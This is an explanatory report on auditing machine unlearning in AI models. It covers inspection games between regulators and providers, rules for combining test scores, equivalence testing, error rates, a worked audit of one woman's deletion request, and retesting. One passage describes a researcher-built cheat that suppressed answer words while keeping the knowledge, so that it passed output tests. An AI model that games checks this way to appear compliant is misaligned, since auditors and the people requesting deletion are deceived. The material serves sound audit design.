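The provider chooses ε, the strength of its unlearning. A larger ε means weaker unlearning and a more accurate model. The auditor chooses a number of inspections, m, each of which costs c. If any inspection finds a problem, the provider pays a fine p and has to redo the unlearning to a minimum standard. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of detection is

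1 − e^(−mε).

At ε = 1, three inspections give a 95% chance of detection. At ε = 0.1, it takes thirty.

The auditor's expected income from fines, minus the cost of inspecting, is p(1 − e^(−mε)) − mc. This is highest when

m = ln(pε/c)/ε,

provided that pε is greater than c. Otherwise inspections cost more than they bring in. The table works this out for a fine 20 times the cost of an inspection. Fractions are averages, since the auditor can vary the number of inspections at random.

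| ε | Best number of inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 97.5% |

The number rises at first and then falls, because very weak unlearning is easy to detect. This leads to what Lin and colleagues call the unlearning audit paradox. When people request more deletions, full compliance reduces the model's accuracy more, so the provider unlearns less thoroughly. If fines are high and there are many requests, the auditor can then save money by inspecting less and still catch more violations.

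The game between the auditor and the provider has a single equilibrium, where neither side would want to change its choice alone. At that equilibrium, the auditor always inspects to some extent, so the provider never ignores deletion requests completely. Larger fines improve compliance, but with diminishing returns. In the simulations, most of the improvement came before the fine reached about twice the cost of an inspection.

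Lin and colleagues also prove that the auditor does better overall by announcing the number of inspections in advance than by keeping it secret, because the announcement lets it influence the provider's choice. In their simulations, the provider benefited too. But an auditor that cares enough about net income from fines will announce fewer inspections, and the provider will respond with weaker unlearning.

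That is a good reason not to judge an audit programme by its income. The photographed woman gains nothing if the regulator saves money while the model forgets less. A regulator should first decide how much forgetting it requires, then look for the cheapest inspections that achieve it.

The detection formula can also overstate the chance of catching a provider, because it assumes the best test that the theory allows. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a simple mechanism with a certified ε of 5, their most sensitive test gave a lower bound of only about 0.3. If a real inspection were only that sensitive, it would catch the provider about 26% of the time instead of 99%. Lin and colleagues also assume that inspections are independent, though they acknowledge that repeated tests of one model may produce the same errors.

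Failing a provider after any single bad result would be unfair. If each inspection has a 5% false alarm rate, 20 independent inspections would fail a fully compliant provider 64% of the time. Under the game, a provider that just meets the minimum standard could also be penalized. In the simulations, where that standard was ε = 0.1, such a provider would be fined about half the time over seven inspections. An acceptance criterion should therefore test whether ε exceeds the permitted level and limit the false rejection rate across the whole series of inspections.

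The simulations were based on a small handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 weights. They are useful for understanding incentives, but a regulator should not use them to set the size of a fine.

### An evaluator inside the company

A company could also give an outside evaluator access similar to an employee's. The evaluator could watch the unlearning run, search the training data for copies of the woman's photographs, and compare hashes of the audited weights and the weights in use. The training internals would stay inside the company. The evaluator would still depend on what the company chose to show them, so proofs and attestations would remain useful.

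The evaluator would also need the right to publish its findings. A company could reasonably redact details of its training data, but it should not be able to redact the verdict, the threshold or the error rates. Long delays in publication would be a problem because the company might replace the audited model before the report came out.

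## How would the measurements combine into a pass or fail decision?

An audit of the photographed woman's request could easily produce a dozen scores from questions that use her picture or her name, recovery tests, and tests of what the model should still know. The acceptance criterion needs a rule for combining these scores into a single pass or fail decision.

### Averages, worst scores and separate minimums

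In 2026 Arslan and Aydemir proposed such a rule, ULTRA, as a "standardized certification metric" in the journal *IEEE Access*, though publication there does not make it an IEEE standard. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) describes ULTRA as having four requirements, which concern the model's behaviour, membership inference, its internal representations and its consistency on retained data. ULTRA combines them by worst case, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

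The invented scores below show why that matters. A score of 100 means that the unlearned model matches the comparison exactly.

| | Minimum | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions by picture | 90 | 98 | 92 |
| Text-only questions | 90 | 42 | 91 |
| Indirect questions | 90 | 95 | 93 |
| Recovery test | 85 | 93 | 91 |
| Related people | 95 | 97 | 91 |
| General ability | 95 | 99 | 92 |
| **Average** (pass mark 85) | | 87.3: pass | 91.7: pass |
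| **Worst score** (pass mark 90) | | 42: fail | 91: pass |
| **Separate minimums** | | fail | fail |

Model A no longer recognises the woman's face but still answers typed questions about her. Averaging the scores accepts it because the other five are high enough. The worst-score rule rejects model A, but it uses the same pass mark for every score, so it accepts model B, which has lost too much of what it should have kept. Setting a separate minimum for each score rejects both models and lets each provider see what to fix.

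The two stricter rules become identical if the auditor divides each gap by its own margin:

W = the largest value of (gap from the comparison) / (permitted gap),

and accepts the model only if W is at most 1. Model A's W is 58/10, or 5.8, and model B's is 9/5, or 1.8.

An average can give similar scores to methods that fail in different ways. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) scores methods by their average gap from a retrained model on four measures: accuracy on retained, forgotten and new data, and the success of membership inference. When the request covered 1% of the data, the average gap was 12.3 points for NegGrad, 11.3 for LUR, and 12.8 for the original model with no unlearning. NegGrad had barely forgotten anything, since its model still classified 96% of the forget set correctly, against 75% for the retrained model. LUR's accuracy on the forget set was within a point of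 the retrained model's, but its accuracy on retained data fell from almost 100% to 77%.

Khan and colleagues proposed a unified score in the earlier version of their paper, but they keep the measurements separate in the current version. They advise anyone who combines the measurements to report the components, the weights and how much the result depends on those weights, and not to present the combined score as proof of erasure.

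The requirements have to follow from the claim being tested. Nearly all the healthy models in the audit had internal representations that had moved farther from the reference, so a worst-case rule with a strict requirement on those representations could reject almost every one. That might suit a claim that records were removed, but not a claim that outputs were suppressed.

### Who has to prove what

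Many audits assume that the model has forgotten, and fail it only if the evidence shows otherwise. Ribero and colleagues' three-sample test and Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit of claimed ε values both work this way. Weaknesses in such an audit benefit the provider because they make the model less likely to fail.

A screen can use too few facts to reject any model, as *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) shows. Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to nine small text models, made 820 unlearned versions and screened each for leftover knowledge. The screen ranked eight facts by how badly a version predicted them, four that it was meant to have forgotten and four that it had never learned. Eight facts can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even the ranking that most strongly suggests leftover knowledge would occur by chance one time in 70, or 1.4%. Because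 up to 20 versions were screened together, rejecting any of them required a probability of 0.25% or less, which no version could reach. With sixteen never-learned facts for comparison, there are 4,845 possible arrangements, and the screen rejected 498 of the 820 versions.

When Yang and Yeung checked the 322 that had avoided rejection, only 28% resembled a model that had never learned the facts closely enough to fall within the variation they typically saw between retrained models.

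Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditor assumes that the model differs from the reference by at least a stated margin, *m*, and accepts the claim only if the data rule that out. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the model is at least *m* above the reference, and the other whether it is at least *m* below. Both tests reject only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −*m* and +*m*.

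Suppose the reference answers 10% of the questions about the woman correctly and *m* is 5 percentage points. The table shows how often each approach would accept two models, one that matches the reference and one that answers 20% correctly.

| Test | Model | 40 questions per model | 1,000 questions per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Matches the reference | 95% | 95% |
| Difference | 10 points too high | 65% | 0% |
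| Equivalence | Matches the reference | about 0% | 96% |
| Equivalence | 10 points too high | about 0% | 0% |

With 40 questions, the difference test accepts the bad model about two times in three. The equivalence test accepts almost no models, because the interval extends about 11 points on each side, so it gives the provider a reason to want a thorough audit.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) points out that unlearning papers typically judge similarity by inspection. It instead uses the two one-sided tests with a 5-point margin fixed in advance.

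If an interval straddles the margin, the auditor has shown neither equivalence nor failure. Yang and Yeung return "uncertified" in such cases. The claim is still not accepted, but the provider may need a larger audit instead of better unlearning. The plan should specify beforehand how many questions the auditor may add, because the false acceptance rate will exceed 5% if the auditor can keep adding questions until the model passes.

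### How wide the margins should be

Fixed limits can be too strict for even the retrained reference to meet. Yang and Yeung at first allowed an error of no more than 0.5 on the retained facts, with a similar limit on damage that remained after the model relearned the forgotten facts. The reference met all the requirements in only one of 45 runs. The original model, which had unlearned nothing, failed the limit on retained facts in 41. Before using a criterion, an auditor should therefore check that the reference passes every requirement and that the original model fails only on forgetting.

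Yang and Yeung then based the margins on how much retrained models differ from one another. They retrained the reference several times for one model in each of five families and found typical differences from 0.82 to 2.92 on their scale of prediction error. With a separate margin for each family, 38 of the 820 versions passed, but 29 of those belonged to the Qwen family, which had the widest margin because its retrained models differed most. When every family had the strictest margin, only four versions passed.

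A margin based only on noise makes the test easier to pass for a provider whose training is erratic. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* offers a better principle. Its 5-point margin is slightly above the 3 to 4 points by which results vary between runs, but below any difference that would help an attacker. If the noise is larger than the largest harmless difference, no suitable margin exists and the auditor can't use that measurement to certify the model.

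### What happens to the error rates

Suppose a criterion has six independent requirements, and each wrongly rejects a sound model 5% of the time. The chance that a sound model fails at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26.

About one sound model in four would fail. The combined rate falls to 10% if each of the six requirements wrongly rejects only 1.7% of sound models, because 1 − 0.983⁶ is about 0.10. This requires asking more questions or accepting wider margins. If the requirements tend to fail together, as they may when they use the same facts, the combined rate is lower than this formula gives.

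False acceptance doesn't build up in the same way. Suppose a model exceeds the margin on text-only questions but is perfect otherwise. To be accepted, it must pass all six tests, and it passes the text-only test at most 5% of the time. The other five tests can only lower its chance of acceptance. If a model truly fails two independent requirements, that chance is at most 0.05², or 0.25%. The auditor can therefore run each test at the 5% level without correction, but only if every requirement is compulsory. Under a rule of "any five out of six", the first model could fail the text-only test and still be accepted.

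The 5% limit also covers only failures that some requirement measures. Yang and Yeung built a deliberate cheat by making the words of the correct answers less likely in the original model's output, which left the knowledge untouched. It passed their full set of output tests in 12 of 45 runs, when the penalty on those words happened to lower the answers to about the level of the reference. A recovery test with further training would have exposed it.

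### An illustrative audit of one request

The numbers in this example are invented. A company fine-tuned a vision-language model on its staff records. The photographed woman has since left the company and asks it to remove the influence of her data from the model. The company can repeat the fine-tuning without her data to produce a retrained reference model. The right-hand column shows what would change if her data had been used in pre-training and retraining were too expensive.

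| Part | With a retrained reference | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Without filters, the March version knows no more about her than the reference does | It knows no more about her than about strangers |
| Preliminary checks | The original model answers 70% of the questions and the reference 10%; no copies of her data remain; the scorer works | The original must do clearly better on her than on strangers; the other checks stay the same |
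| Facts | 60 facts that the original model knew | Only facts that nobody could infer from the remaining data |
| Inputs | New photographs, or her name; written answers, and multiple choice with ten options | Same |
| Forgetting margin | Within 15 points of the reference | Within 15 points of the score for strangers |
| Recovery budget | £50 of training per model on half the facts, tested on the other half; then the halves swap | The control is a copy of the unlearned model, trained and tested on a stranger's facts |
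| Retained abilities | Compared with the reference | Compared with the original model |
| Sample sizes | 720 questions for each forgetting score, 2,000 about colleagues, 8,000 on general ability | Same, plus questions about many strangers |
| Permitted errors | False acceptance 5%, false rejection 10% | Same |

The 720 questions consist of twelve versions for each of the 60 facts. If answers about the same fact have a correlation of 0.3, the 720 questions provide as much information as 720/(1 + 11 × 0.3), or about 167, independent questions. Because there are seven requirements, each may wrongly reject about 1.5% of sound models. With so few independent questions, meeting that limit takes a margin of nearly 15 points, which a regulator might reasonably refuse as too loose. A request covering ten similar people would supply ten times as many facts and allow a margin of about 5 points, but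 it would test the group's average and could miss one person whose information the model still retained.

The auditor obtains these results:

| Requirement | Reference | Unlearned model | Difference in points (90% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By picture, written answers | 10% | 12% | +2 (−4 to +8) | Pass |
| By picture, multiple choice | 12% | 9% | −3 (−9 to +3) | Pass |
| By name, written answers | 10% | 13% | +3 (−3 to +9) | Pass |
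| By name, multiple choice | 12% | 40% | +28 (+21 to +35) | Fail |
| Recovery: at most 15 above | 14% | 24% | +10 (+3 to +17) | Not shown |
| Colleagues: at most 5 below | 80% | 79% | −1 (−3 to +1) | Pass |
| General ability: at most 3 below | 70% | 69% | −1 (−2 to 0) | Pass |

The claim fails because, when a question gives the woman's name, the model has learned not to write the answer but can still pick it from a list. The average difference across the four forgetting scores is only 7.5 points, so averaging them would have hidden this.

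Fixing the multiple-choice result would not be enough to pass, because the recovery interval reaches 17 points and the limit is 15. Adding more wordings of each question would not bring it under the limit. With 60 facts and a correlation of 0.3, even unlimited wordings would provide only as much information as 200 independent questions, and the interval would still reach about 16 points. The company would have to reduce the recovery, or the auditor would have to find more facts to test.

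### Setting the limit without a retrained reference

The statistical advantage of comparing with strangers is that the auditor can easily ask thousands of questions about them, which makes the error on that side of the comparison very small. In the example, the interval for written answers would narrow from about ±5.4 points to ±3.8. The weakness is that answers about the woman may be easier to guess than answers about strangers.

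Yang and Yeung prove, under strong assumptions, that an evaluator can reliably choose a well-unlearned model without seeing the reference only if the evaluator can work out the reference's forgetting level from other observations. The evaluator can get that level from facts about strangers when the forgotten facts are arbitrary, like a telephone number, but not when a model could infer them from data it keeps, as in TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The retrained model's prediction error on the forgotten authors was between 0.5 and 2, because their answers follow familiar patterns, while its error on comparison questions it had never seen was about 8. No unlearned model could reach 8 by forgetting properly, and the screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs.

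They also suggest a way to find out which situation applies. The evaluator takes a version of the model from before it learned the fact, puts the retained evidence in the prompt, and calculates

headroom = error of the earlier model with the evidence − error of the original model.

A large value means the retained evidence doesn't reveal the fact, so strangers are a fair comparison. A value near zero means a model could infer the fact anyway. In controlled experiments on text, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true figure. The website of the woman's employer might reveal her job but not her illness, so only the illness would belong in the test. A provider may not have a version of the model from before it learned about her in pre-training. A different model that was never trained on data about her might serve instead, but an auditor would have to validate it first.

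### How long a verdict lasts

A verdict applies to one version of the model, and later deletion requests can change the model many times. In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after 100 requests in a row. They fine-tuned two vision-language models on 1,000 invented medical reports and labour contracts, then applied six unlearning methods to groups of seven people at a time. The test questions come with the full document, a copy that hides private details, or no picture. Hiding the details matters because a model can read an answer off the full document without remembering it.

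The table shows Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on picture questions after the first and hundredth requests. The last column gives results from a separate test of general visual ability.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 91.2% → 89.1% | 88.9% → 88.1% | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| GD | 88.2% → 25.3% | 81.8% → 45.5% | 65.8% → 44.7% |
| MANU | 88.2% → 21.8% | 71.5% → 25.2% | 67.9% → 10.3% |
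| MMUnlearner | 76.5% → 33.3% | 75.5% → 42.7% | 76.3% → 68.0% |

After one request, GD and MANU had removed almost nothing. After 100, forget accuracy was much lower, but so was accuracy on people the models should have remembered. MANU hardly distinguished between the two groups. Damage can also be sudden. With MMUnlearner, LLaVA-1.5-7B's general ability was 53.4% after 50 requests and 12.1% after 100, so an audit at the halfway point would have missed this drop.

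Forgotten facts can return as well. Every ten requests, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on everyone deleted so far, using the documents with hidden details. They define rebound as

max(0, accuracy now − accuracy at the previous check).

MMUnlearner's average rebound was 1.95 points per check over the first 50 requests and 5.45 over all 100. MANU's was 0.34, but its answers about forgotten people scored 0.45 out of 2 for fluency, so it had few readable answers in which facts could return. The measure is limited for an auditor because the group of deleted people grows between checks, which can shift the average by itself, and because one person's facts can come back while the average stays flat.

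An auditor should therefore keep each person's list of facts and retest individuals after later requests. Testing everyone would soon become expensive, so the auditor can test a random sample instead. If facts have returned for 5% of earlier requesters, a sample of 59 people will include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

A sensible certificate would state an expiry date and the events that end it sooner. Any change to the weights, including compression and another deletion, should trigger at least a short set of questions about the woman. If the claim concerns output suppression, a change to the filters, the system prompt or the retrieval index should trigger them too. The full audit should be repeated on a fixed schedule, with new photographs and wordings each time. Yang and Yeung kept a sealed set of wordings for their final validation and used it only once. If a recovery attack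 appears that needs fewer resources, the recovery test should be run again even if the model is unchanged. If the weights are published, a new recovery test should allow the attacker far more resources.

False rejections also add up over repeated audits. If each audit has a 10% chance of failing a sound model, and the audits are independent, a sound model audited every month has a 72% chance of failing at least once a year. The auditor should therefore run a confirmatory test after a failed retest, before the certificate is withdrawn. But this gives an inadequate model two chances to pass, which raises the false acceptance rate from 5% to nearly 10% unless the auditor lowers the rate for each test to about 2.5%. A provider that could submit the same inadequate model five times, with fresh questions each time, would have up to a 23% chance of getting it accepted. The auditor should require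 a real change to the model before a new application, and count the earlier attempts when setting the error rate.
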